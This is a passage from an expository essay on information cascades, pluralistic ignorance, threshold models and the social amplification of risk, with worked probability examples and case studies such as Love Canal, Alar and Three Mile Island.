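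Imagine people deciding in turn whether to use a new device that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each person privately runs a check that is right 70% of the time, and sees what everyone before her chose but not the results of their checks. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own check, as in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). Suppose the device is in fact dangerous.

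Ann chooses first, based only on her own check. There is a 30% chance that it wrongly shows the device to be safe, in which case she uses it. Bob can work out Ann's result from her choice. If his own result matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it differs, the two results cancel out and he goes by his own. Either way, his choice also reveals his result.

If Ann and Bob have both used the device, Carol knows that two checks came out safe. Even if her own check shows danger, it is outnumbered two to one, so she uses the device too. Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have used it whatever her check showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. Like her, he has two safe results besides his own check, so he also uses the device, and so does everyone after him.

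The first two checks can come out in three ways:

| First two checks | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrongly show the device to be safe | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone afterwards uses it |
| Both correctly show danger | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone afterwards avoids it |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | They cancel out, and Carol starts afresh |

If the checks cancel out, Carol and Dan take over the roles of Ann and Bob, with the same probabilities. Only a matching pair can start a cascade, and 9 of every 58 matching pairs are wrong, so the chance that everyone eventually settles on a false "all safe" is 9/58, or about 15.5%. A cascade usually starts early, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1%. In the 1992 version of the model, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, which makes Bob's choice less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade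 to about 25%.

Carol is right to copy Ann and Bob, because her own check would mislead her 30% of the time. She is not hiding any worry, and she has not misjudged what they think. But everyone who comes later is worse off. If 101 people pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. When people copy each other instead, a million of them may be using the device based on only two checks.

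An outsider who sees the million users therefore has about as much evidence as if she had seen two independent results. She may have less evidence if people expected the device to be safe from the start. If they begin with the earlier 10% probability of danger and think using a dangerous device is as bad as avoiding a safe one, Ann will use the device even if her check shows danger, because her estimate of the danger rises only to about 21%. Everybody else will also use it whatever their checks show, so nobody's choice is evidence about whether the device is safe.

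A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose that, after a million people have adopted the device, someone publishes a test that is as accurate as one private check, and it shows danger. The test cancels one of the two favourable results behind the cascade, leaving the next person with one result in favour of safety. If her own check shows danger, the evidence is evenly balanced, so she follows her own check and avoids the device. The published test does not prove that the device is dangerous, but people's choices now reveal their evidence again, and those who come later can learn from them.

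In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that with coin tosses, even a public test less accurate than one person's private check can break a cascade. They also calculate how much a steady supply of public information would help. With private checks that are 75% accurate, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time if nothing is published. This rises to 86% with an average of one public result per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. They conclude that the huge number of people who already smoke is no reason to avoid investigating the effects of smoking.

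An expert who goes first can make a cascade start even sooner. If Ann's check is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Bob should follow her whatever his own check shows, and the whole crowd relies on one person. Everyone after Bob would do better if Ann were slightly less accurate than the rest, because Bob would then use his own check and reveal what it showed. When a respected specialist speaks first and her colleagues raise no objection, an observer may be learning only what the specialist thinks.

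Real people are less cut off from one another than Ann and Bob. They can explain their choices, and they can often see what happened to those who went first. If the device injured people within a week, news of the injuries would soon break the cascade, but slower harm might not. The model also allows only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the later review that people who can adjust their actions to small changes in belief usually reveal much more, and the group can eventually learn the truth. Silence reveals less, because someone who is certain that a technology is safe and someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster may both say nothing, even though their answers would differ if they were asked for a number.

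### When silence is strong evidence

A calm crowd may be well informed. If many people know enough to recognise a danger, judge it independently and are free to speak, their silence is very strong evidence of safety, even if each of them would be fairly unlikely to speak up about a danger.

Suppose twenty such people would each raise the alarm 20% of the time if there were a danger and 10% of the time if there were none. The silence of any one of them has a likelihood ratio of 8/9, which barely reduces a 10% risk. But if they judge independently, rather than watching one another, the ratios multiply, and (8/9)²⁰ is about 0.095. Silence from all twenty then reduces the risk to about 1%, slightly lower than after silence from the single source that noticed 90% of dangers.

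Complete silence from twenty people like this would be unusual, however. Even with no danger, at least one would raise a false alarm 88% of the time. In a large group, a few worried people are therefore weak evidence of danger, and a calm majority is weak evidence of safety. With a thousand such observers, about 100 would raise the alarm over something harmless and about 200 over something dangerous. Most would say nothing in either case, but someone who knew roughly how many people usually raise the alarm over harmless things could tell the two apart almost perfectly by counting the alarms.

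Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if a source reliably provides evidence about a subject whenever there is something to find, the absence of good evidence for a claim is good enough evidence to believe that the claim is false. The condition is demanding, but people rely on sources that meet it every day. For example, they can believe that the Eiffel Tower is still standing because they would have heard if it had collapsed.

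Whether a technology meets the condition depends on the particular harm. Suppose that millions of people in many countries have taken the same blood-pressure tablet for ten years. If it made one patient in fifty faint within an hour, thousands of doctors would have seen it happen, and most would have had no reason to keep quiet. The lack of complaints is therefore excellent evidence that the tablet doesn't cause fainting at that rate. If it slightly raised the risk of a common cancer after fifteen years, the same doctors would have seen nothing unusual to report, so their silence is no evidence about the cancer.

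## How badly do people misjudge how worried others are?

To measure how badly people misjudge one another's worry, researchers ask them for their own views and for the views they expect others to hold, then compare the average guess with the actual average. Psychologists first did this with students, and later surveys have covered most of the world. Researchers have repeatedly found that people underestimate how concerned others are, although part of the gap comes from the way people guess percentages.

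### Students and alcohol

Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland studied silence in the classroom in 1987. Princeton University's *Pluralistic Ignorance* quotes their definition of the term, in which a person believes that her private thoughts and feelings differ from other people's even though her public behaviour is identical. A confused student, for example, knows why she is keeping quiet but assumes her classmates are quiet because they understand.

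In 1993, Miller and Deborah Prentice measured a similar mistake about drinking at Princeton. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs three of their surveys and describes the designs. In the first, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. They rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. Any one student could be right about that, but as a group they were wrong, because the average student's comfort is the average of all the students' own ratings.

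The second survey, of 242 students, added a question about friends and varied whether students rated themselves or other people first, in case the order affected their answers. In the third, 94 students answered questions about the university's ban on beer kegs. The misperception appeared each time, and it was associated with less willingness to act and more alienation.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, report that the students also overestimated how uniform their peers' views were. They describe an older survey, by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz, that shows how far students misjudged their peers' attitudes to drinking. Almost two thirds of students personally agreed that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive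 statements as their own view, but over 60% chose one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

Prentice and Miller also followed students through a semester. According to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), by December the men had moved their private attitudes towards the supposed norm, while the women mostly kept their own views and felt alienated. The men's mistaken belief about the norm had thus become partly true. Hidden unease can therefore fade without anyone expressing it.

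Students may play down their comfort with drinking in these surveys to look responsible to a researcher. An experiment by Schroeder and Prentice suggests that this doesn't fully explain the results. New students attended a discussion about either how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, those who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the other group. They could have underreported their drinking, but both groups had the same reason to do so.

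### Concern about climate change

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of Americans were worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that used the same survey company and policy descriptions. In the polls, 66% of Americans were worried, but the average guess was 43%. Support for a carbon tax was 67%, and the average guess was 37%. Between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low, depending on the question.

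Democrats, Republicans and independents all thought that fewer than half of Americans were worried. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 percentage points lower than Democrats', which fits people's well-known tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, found this egocentric bias in six surveys of the American and Chinese publics and of US political and intellectual elites. Most of these people also underestimated how common pro-climate views were. The two errors can occur together because a Democrat can guess higher than a Republican while both guess well below the truth.

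Sparkman and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence on the causes. Among people with the same politics, those who lived in more conservative states or followed conservative news gave lower estimates. Perceptions may also lag behind changes in opinion by decades, particularly where no law yet reflects the change. People judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than national opinion, so unfamiliarity with distant parts of the country does not seem to be the problem.

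The same gap appears outside the United States. The Global Climate Change Survey asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% were willing, while people believed that only 43% were. In the paper's own analysis, the gap averaged 28.7 points across countries, and was 44 points in Guinea and 13 in France. People guessed higher in countries where a larger share was willing, so they had some idea of what others thought, but their guesses were still too low.

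Mildenberger and Tingley also tested whether correcting such a belief changes a person's own position. Americans who learned that 98% of the Chinese public believe global warming is happening became more supportive of a climate agreement between the two countries. For *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues showed a summary of German polls on climate change to half of a sample of 2,801 people in Germany. Two weeks later, those people still gave higher estimates of public support, but their own attitudes and intentions had barely changed.

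The two results are compatible. The Americans were judging a bargain and had just received evidence about whether the other side would keep it. The Germans had learned that their fellow citizens agreed with them, which gave existing supporters of climate policy little reason to change their minds.

### How much of the gap is a guessing error?

On many subjects, people usually overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, apply this pattern to Americans' inflated guesses about minorities. Americans polled by YouGov also guessed that 65% of adults had at least a high school degree, when the true figure was 89%. Graduates concealing their education is not a plausible explanation for that error. A low guess about a large majority is therefore not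 enough to show that people are unduly pessimistic about one another.

The drift towards the middle can even be sensible. Someone who is unsure of a percentage does well to combine her own impressions with a starting point based on what percentages are usually like. A common model does this with log-odds, the logarithm of the share who agree divided by the share who don't:

log-odds of guess = w × log-odds of true figure + (1 − w) × log-odds of starting point.

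The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when people are less sure. A starting point of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the guess must stay on the same side of 50% as the true figure. If the true figure is 66%, the guess could be 55% but not 43%.

YouGov's figures give a rough estimate of how much of the climate gap this drift explains. Respondents guessed 58% both for a group that made up 57% of adults and for one that made up 70%, so drift alone should produce a guess of about 58% when the true figure is 66%. When the true figure is 80%, a straight line between YouGov's figures for 70% and 89% gives a guess of about 62%.

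| Question | Actual | Average guess | Guess expected from drift | Gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change (Sparkman and colleagues) | 66% | 43% | 58% | 15 of 23 points |
| Supports a carbon tax (same survey) | 67% | 37% | 58% | 21 of 30 points |
| Supports a Green New Deal (same survey) | 66% | 38% | 58% | 20 of 28 points |
| Supports renewables on public land (same survey) | 80% | 43% | 62% | 19 of 37 points |
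| Would give 1% of income (Powdthavee and Geiger) | 69% | 43% | 58% | 15 of 26 points |

Between half and 70% of each gap is left over. This is a crude comparison, because YouGov asked only Americans, and about things like marriage and schooling that are easier to observe than opinions on a carbon tax. But even people who knew nothing about climate opinion and started from 50% would not guess 37% or 43%. In 11 of the 125 countries in the global survey, half or fewer of the people were willing to give. A drift towards 50% should have raised the average guess in those countries above the true figure or left it unchanged, but the average guess was too low there as well.

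A study that did not ask for percentages also found underestimation. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked 499 Americans how many generations into the future their moral concern extended, up to a limit of 50. The average was 28, but a second sample of the same size guessed 21. The first group also thought society should consider 17 future generations when making collective decisions, while the second guessed 13. A pull towards the middle of the scale doesn't explain the guess of 13, because it would have raised that guess towards 25.

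The misjudgements in that study were modest, about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The answers also varied widely, so people who chose very high numbers may have raised the average well above what a typical American would say. If so, someone who pictured a typical American could guess below the average without being pessimistic.

The drift could explain much more of the climate gap if people start from a figure below 50%. With a weight of about 0.2, which fits YouGov's figures, and a starting point of one third, a true 66% would produce a guess of about 40%, close to what Sparkman and colleagues found. Some evidence supports such a low starting point. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on five surveys in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. In the first, 37% of participants said they would donate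 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and the average guess was 34%. A drift towards 50% would have pushed the average guess above 37%.

But a starting point of one third needs explaining too, since YouGov's respondents seem to have started from a little over half when they guessed about marriage and religion. People who assume, before seeing any evidence, that only a third of others care about the climate are already being pessimistic. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede says only that "part of" what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance could come from the general way people estimate proportions. The drift seems to account for a third to a half of the climate gap, and most of the remainder seems to be real pessimism about other people. Some of that pessimism may have little to do with climate, as people may expect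 little of one another whenever a question involves paying for a common good.

### Saying and doing

All these comparisons assume that survey answers show what people really think. In the same survey by Tiede and colleagues, the participants who had said whether they would donate then got the chance to. Although 37% had said they would, only 4% did. The average guess was that 23% had donated. So people slightly underestimated how many others would say they were willing to donate, and greatly overestimated how many would do it.

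The other 33% may still have been sincere about their concern. As Tiede points out, people might have given more with more time to think and a choice of recipient, and 1% of household income is a lot to hand over during a survey. But the result shows why a country can look calm even when a large majority of people say they are worried, since most of them do nothing that a neighbour could see. A neighbour who concludes that few people are worried is wrong, though she may be right to expect that few will act.

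Other people's silence also affects what someone is willing to say. Barnfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim, in which American psychology students were more willing to discuss climate change when they believed their peers shared their views. If people talk less because they think they are in a minority, others hear less concern and make the same mistake. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German researcher on public opinion, called this process the spiral of silence. It can continue until something interrupts it, even if no one is calm.

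### Kuran's hidden majorities

The spiral is stronger where people can be punished for speaking, as in Timur Kuran's account of preference falsification. Someone who praises a government she hates protects herself, but she also makes its support look larger, which makes objecting riskier for the next person. A government that most people oppose can appear secure for decades because each opponent's show of support makes the others afraid to object.

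The same mechanism makes such a government fragile. The police cannot arrest everyone and neighbours cannot shun half the street, so each person would rather be honest once some number of others dissent openly, and that number varies from person to person. If a few people speak, that may be enough for a few more to join them, who in turn bring in others. The opinions people express in public can therefore change in weeks, even if their private opinions changed years earlier or not at all.

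Kuran's account applies in a weaker form to people who worry about a chemical or a new machine. Few of them risk prison for saying so, but they may risk a job, a friendship or a reputation for good sense, and those penalties also shrink when others have spoken first.

### Granovetter's thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already modeled such chain reactions mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to alarm.

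Suppose 100 residents of a town are all privately worried about fumes from a factory, but each will complain publicly only once a certain number of others have. This threshold is 0 for one resident, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The resident with a threshold of 0 complains first, which prompts the resident with a threshold of 1 to complain. Their two complaints then prompt the resident with a threshold of 2. Each new complaint brings in one more person until all 100 have complained.

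If one resident's threshold rose from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stayed the same, the first resident would still complain, but nobody would follow. Two residents would need to see two complaints before joining, and the other 97 would need to see more.

Every resident in both towns is worried, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 in the first to 49.51 in the second. Yet a visiting reporter would see an outraged community in the first town and a lone crank in the second. Granovetter made the same point about how newspapers would describe his two crowds. A survey about the fumes would not distinguish the towns, because a worried resident gives the same answer whether their threshold is 1 or 2.

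The example relies on an unusually even spread of thresholds, with exactly one resident at each value from 0 to 99. Suppose instead that each resident's threshold is a random whole number in that range. Nobody complains if nobody has a threshold of 0, which happens in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of such towns. In about 69% of them, no more than five people complain. All 100 complain in only 101⁹⁹/100¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. When thresholds vary this way, a town where everyone is worried will usually stay nearly silent.

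A single complaint from an outsider can also restart the stalled town. If a doctor from elsewhere complains about the fumes, there are two complaints, and the two residents with a threshold of 2 join in. That makes four, so the residents with thresholds of 3 and 4 follow, and so on until everyone has complained. Nobody in the town has become more worried or learned anything new about the factory. Anyone who had taken the earlier quiet for contentment would be surprised, and the residents might be too, since none of them knew the others' thresholds.

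This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy others' choices because they treat them as evidence. Granovetter's residents already have their own view of the fumes and only want others to complain with them. They may also know how worried the others are. A resident might have seen a survey showing that the whole town is worried and still wait for two neighbours to complain first, because private agreement will not protect her from the factory's owners.

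The spread of thresholds matters as much as their average. If everyone in the town would complain only after two others had, the average threshold would be just 2, but nobody would start. A simulation in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) may illustrate this. It ran discussions among 20 copies of a language model, 16 of which were told to oppose a policy privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these dissenters failed to oppose it in public. One agent then openly objected and asked whether it was alone. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose sharply afterwards in at most 26% of scenarios.

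YS concludes that such simulations make social norms look more stable than they are among people. One possible reason is that he gave every agent the same character, so few may have been willing to follow the first objector. He also instructed the dissenters to fit in, although most still conformed without that instruction. The result is little guide to how often human crowds break their silence, but it shows that one person speaking honestly may change nothing if everyone else needs to hear several people do so first.

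Unlike in the model, people in real towns see what happens on their own street rather than a running total of complaints, they change their minds, and they give more weight to a complaint from a respected neighbour than to one from a stranger. A town may therefore have several small outcries that don't spread beyond a neighbourhood. Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance, because people may not know their own until the situation arises.

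After a sudden outcry, it is hard to tell how many people had been worried all along. Once alarm becomes respectable, people who were never worried have a reason to say they always were, just as worried people earlier had a reason to seem calm. Private surveys taken before the outcry are much better evidence than these later accounts, but they exist only if somebody thought to conduct them. Kuran concluded that people in Eastern Europe had been worried all along, and there is a good deal of other evidence for that.

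## Why do some hazards cause alarm while others are ignored?

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of people how risky they considered 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, above guns, smoking, alcohol and driving (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Medical and scientific experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming.

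When the researchers asked the students and League members to estimate how many deaths each item caused in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. Their fear must have come from something other than the deaths they expected in an average year.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein looked for the source of such fears with what they called the psychometric method. Participants rated each hazard on nine scales in the first study and on 18 in a later study of 90 hazards. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly. Many of the average ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method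 that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions.

Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the pattern. Dread is high for hazards that people find frightening, cannot control, and think could kill many at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Bicycles score low on both, handguns score high only on dread, microwave ovens score high only on unfamiliarity, and nuclear power is near the top on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they called it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths much more closely.

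As the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has pointed out, part of this result is close to circular, because anyone who dreads something will also call it risky. But the public's ranking need not be a mistake. Technical analysts usually multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do, which makes a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths equal to one certain death. Someone who minds the first more, or who cares whether the victims agreed to the risk, may have the facts right but hold different values from the analysts.

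### Three Mile Island and signal value

In March 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged that the escaped radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and less use of reactors around the world. In *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

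Slovic argues that people respond to an accident's signal value, meaning what they infer from it about the chance of further and worse accidents. A train wreck can kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

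Bayes' rule shows why alarm at an accident that hurt nobody can be reasonable. Suppose engineers expect one serious accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, critics expect one in every 500, and a citizen gives the critics a 10% chance of being right. The chance of a serious accident within the first 500 years of combined operation is 63% if the critics are right and 5% if the engineers are. If one happens, she should think it about 59% likely that the critics are right, even if nobody was hurt. A train wreck with fifty deaths would hardly change her estimate of how dangerous trains are, because she already knew roughly how often they crash.

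The 1979 accident explains only part of what happened to nuclear power afterward. According to the Los Angeles Times, opinion had been turning against nuclear power throughout the 1970s, and 63% of Americans were opposed by 1980. Scheider (2007) argues in *Nuclear power's costs and perils* that high costs did more than fear to stop investment over the next 25 years. Cost and fear overlap as explanations, since stricter safety rules also make reactors more expensive.

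People also judge a hazard by how those in charge behave. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that if a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are concealing the risk. Reassurance can have a similar effect. When regulators say that a contaminant in the water poses very little risk compared with other things, people may take this to mean that the regulators don't care who gets hurt.

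### From an event to a public response

Kasperson, Slovic and their colleagues wanted to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. In their framework, social processes amplify or attenuate a risk, making the response to it larger or smaller than expert estimates of the harm would suggest. They took the idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a message, strengthens some parts, weakens or drops others, and sends on the new version.

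The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. Signals about it pass through what are known in the framework as stations. These are the scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, journalists, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and colleagues. Each station notices only some of the signals, interprets them in light of its values and what its peers think, and passes on its own version. Amplification is more likely when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, the story is dramatic, or the wording brings frightening images to mind. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the media reported that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days.

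The public then responds, perhaps by protesting, moving away or refusing to buy a product. These responses affect house prices, insurance costs and regulation, and other people treat those effects as further signals. Kasperson and colleagues compare the spreading effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, and sometimes whole industries. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

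Responding to a danger can even increase it. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest parts of running one.

### How the same stations keep hazards quiet

A station can amplify one part of a risk and attenuate another. In 1984, amid public concern about chemicals in food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide. The agency focused on exposure through food and water, although it knew that people were also breathing in significant amounts from leaded petrol. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water from the start, but not about the risk from the air.

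Kasperson and colleagues give examples of serious, well-documented hazards that aroused little public interest: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins in peanut butter. They add that some attenuation of risk is necessary, because nobody could cope with worrying about every risk they meet each day.

When a hazard's harm is slow to appear, people find it more frightening once they think about it, but they are also less likely to think about it at all. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is an example. Slovic's psychometric research implies that radon should frighten people, because it is invisible and its harm takes years to appear. But his participants were rating hazards that a researcher had put in front of them. In ordinary life, radon causes no accident for a journalist to report, its victims die one at a time, and no company released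 it.

*Hidden Hazards*, a 1991 essay by Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, who helped develop the framework, examines dangers that grow unnoticed until they become disasters. Some build up slowly across so many countries that there is no visible crisis in any one place. Others fall on people at the edges of society, whom those at the centre rarely hear from, much like the Detroit residents whose complaints about the police never reached the newspaper. Still others stay hidden because dealing with them would conflict with beliefs that people prize. The essay also covers harms that standard assessments leave out, and technologies that threaten a society's values faster than its institutions can respond. *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk* (Kasperson and Kasperson, 1996) accordingly treats a risk's effects as depending in large part on how institutions process it.

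### Love Canal as an availability cascade

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how visible alarm can produce more alarm. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each public expression of worry makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so more people find it plausible and say so. Some of them have little evidence of their own and rely on what others seem to believe, as in an information cascade. Others privately doubt the danger but hide their doubts for fear of what people will think. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and they call people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

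Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. After heavy rain in 1976, residents and the local press began to worry that the chemicals were resurfacing. Officials found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978, the EPA confirmed this but said the levels were not threatening.

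That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read frightening stories in the *Niagara Falls Gazette* and began going door to door, urging her neighbours to report any change in their health, even two more pimples than last month. In August, the state health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. The advice caused more alarm, because other residents wanted to know why it was safe for them to stay. New York's governor, who was facing a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

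Some scientists soon said the dangers were overblown, but anyone who questioned the data risked being accused of a cover-up. In 1980, someone leaked a government study that had found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. The study made the front page of the *New York Times*, although other scientists later discredited it. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had little influence on what followed. That May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In 1987, Americans still ranked such sites as the country's worst environmental problem.

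### Were people wrong to be alarmed?

Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. They contrast the billions spent on Superfund with the little attention governments gave to smoking, which they say killed about 400,000 Americans a year, or to poor diet and lack of exercise, which killed about 300,000.

New York's health department later traced more than 6,000 former residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) compared their deaths from 1979 to 1996 with those in the rest of the state, excluding New York City. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) did the same for new cancers. A ratio of 1 in the table means the former residents fared the same as other people in the state.

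| Outcome | Ratio to state rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury or poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

The excess of heart attacks disappeared when the researchers compared residents with the population of their county, so it may reflect a regional difference. The excess of deaths from injury, including suicides and car accidents, remained. The researchers could not rule out psychological stress or the chemicals' effects on the nervous system as causes. If stress was the cause, some of the deaths might have resulted from the alarm itself.

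The evidence about babies is more worrying. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found a significantly raised risk of premature birth among children born at Love Canal before the relocation. It also found that people who had lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two of its chemicals in their blood, which undermines Kuran and Sunstein's doubt about whether contamination had occurred. EPA's *America's Children and the Environment* (2022) reports that studies elsewhere have found possible links between living near contaminated sites and birth defects.

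Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that the former residents were still fairly young in 1996, so some illnesses might not have appeared yet. The figures rule out a general wave of deaths after 1978, but not a moderate increase in rare cancers. They also describe people who had moved away, so they would look reassuring if the evacuation prevented illness. Nobody can know how the families would have fared had they stayed.

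The dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit from falling early, is partly about the size of the cancer risk. In 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. After the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the estimate, schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. At one in 250,000, the same children would have had roughly 80 to 100 cancers.

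In *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, Negin agrees that viewers overreacted by mistaking a long-term risk for an immediate one, but notes that the EPA still decided in late 1989 to ban Alar. The agency had proposed a ban years earlier and then backed away, according to NRDC's *All About Alar*. A 1994 Los Angeles Times article, however, reports that a panel of international experts considered traces of Alar in food safe. Even on the EPA's figures, both sides could be partly right. Preventing 80 to 100 cancers could justify banning a chemical whose main benefits were cheaper harvesting and better-looking apples, but those figures did not mean that a glass of juice was dangerous.

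Negin found about eighty articles from 1995 and 1996 that commented on whether Alar had been dangerous, and all but a handful called the episode a false alarm. He blames a public relations campaign by the food industry. If he is right, reassurance can spread the way alarm does, with each writer relying on what others have said.

Kuran and Sunstein write that their argument does not depend on their choice of examples. This is true of the mechanism, which can spread a true belief as well as a false one, and they acknowledge that campaigns to raise alarm sometimes draw attention to long-neglected problems. The choice of examples matters more for their proposal to insulate officials from public pressure, because whether that would save lives depends on how often the public is wrong and the officials are right.

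### Tests and criticisms

Experiments suggest that alarm can change without any change in the hazard. In two experiments using invented news stories about a hazard, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, found that readers perceived more risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, although the information about the risk was the same. Conversely, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that when the cancer risk from arsenic in water was vividly described, a tenfold difference in that risk did not change what people would pay to remove it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, writes that people who ignore probability may also treat a substantial lifetime risk as if it did not exist.

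Outside the laboratory, a study also called *Social amplification of risk* analysed the physical harm, media coverage, public perceptions, and social and economic effects of 128 hazard events. It found that amplification substantially shaped the social and economic effects and varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. This is evidence that public reactions are not random, but a correlation across events cannot show whether coverage caused concern or journalists were responding to existing concern.

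The main conceptual objection is that "amplified" assumes a correct level of response. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. They argue that technical estimates leave out real harms, such as lost trust and economic damage, so amplification can correct an estimate that was too narrow. But they also describe attenuation as leading to "underestimation and underresponse", which makes sense only if some responses are better than others. The framework is easier to defend if the expert estimate is just a reference point, which a response can be above or below without being wrong.

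Even hindsight may not show whether the response to a hazard was right. *Coping with Stigma* discusses the British beef scare of the 1990s, when a dozen young people died of a disease resembling one found in cattle, and farmers had to destroy hundreds of thousands of animals. A low death toll afterwards could mean that the slaughter and the consumer boycott were a public health triumph that prevented an epidemic, or that they were a costly mistake because beef was never very dangerous.

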